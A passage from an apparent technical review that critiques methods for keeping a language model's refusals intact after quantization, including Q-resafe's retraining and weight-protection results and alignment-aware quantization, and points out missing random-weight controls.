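Al Hakim and colleagues report that their method reduces the loss of both safety and fairness. Some improvement is likely whichever weights the method picks, because keeping any weights at 16 bits reduces the total rounding error. To show that the score itself helps, an experiment would have to protect the same number of randomly chosen weights and find a smaller benefit.

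*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains part of a model that is already quantized. For each prompt, it collects a reply from the original model and one from the quantized copy, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the copy to prefer the original's reply. The training changes only the weights with the highest SNIP scores, the measure that Wei and colleagues used to locate refusal. The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat with different shares of trainable weights. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that succeed, and MT-Bench measures the general quality of replies.

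| Weights updated | Attack success | Training time (GPU hours) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The rise to 42.2% in the last row comes from a model with no repair at all, yet Chen and colleagues take it as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is essential. The model in the first row needs no identification, because training changes every weight, and it has the best results for both safety and quality. Selection does save training time, 0.9 hours at the default setting of 60%. But the main experiments include no run that updates a random 60% of weights, so they can't show that the SNIP score matters even for this saving.

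Most of the damage in this test probably comes from fine-tuning rather than rounding. The 42.2% is almost identical to the result for QLoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model while quantizing it. QLoRA gives 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4 bits, so the number of bits hardly matters.

A second version of Q-resafe is closer to layer protection. It requires no training and keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits while rounding the others to 4. Chen and colleagues tested it under six settings for random sampling of replies. Attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 18–30% for the original model, 30–42% for an ordinary AWQ copy and 18–31% for the protected copy. In Gemma-7B, it rose from about 10% to 15–18% under AWQ and hardly rose with protection.

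This is direct evidence that keeping some weights at full precision can preserve refusal, but doing so may take a lot of memory. Unless Chen and colleagues changed their default, they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, so their "4-bit" model averages 11.2 bits per weight. The natural comparison would then be a good 8-bit copy. Their 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama was nearly as unsafe as the 4-bit one, at 29–39%, which is odd because rounding to 8 bits normally does very little.

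The noise tests by Qi and colleagues, which included a random control, suggest that the SNIP score finds weights that refusal depends on. Protecting those weights may still not be the best use of extra bits, because a quantized model has errors in all the other weights too.

Alignment-aware quantization, a method by Wee and colleagues, adds a safety term and changes how rounding works in every layer instead of selecting layers or weights for higher precision. Its small gain on SafetyBench doesn't show that it preserves refusals. But it needs no extra bits, so it is a demanding baseline for layer protection, which would have to preserve enough additional refusals to justify its extra memory.
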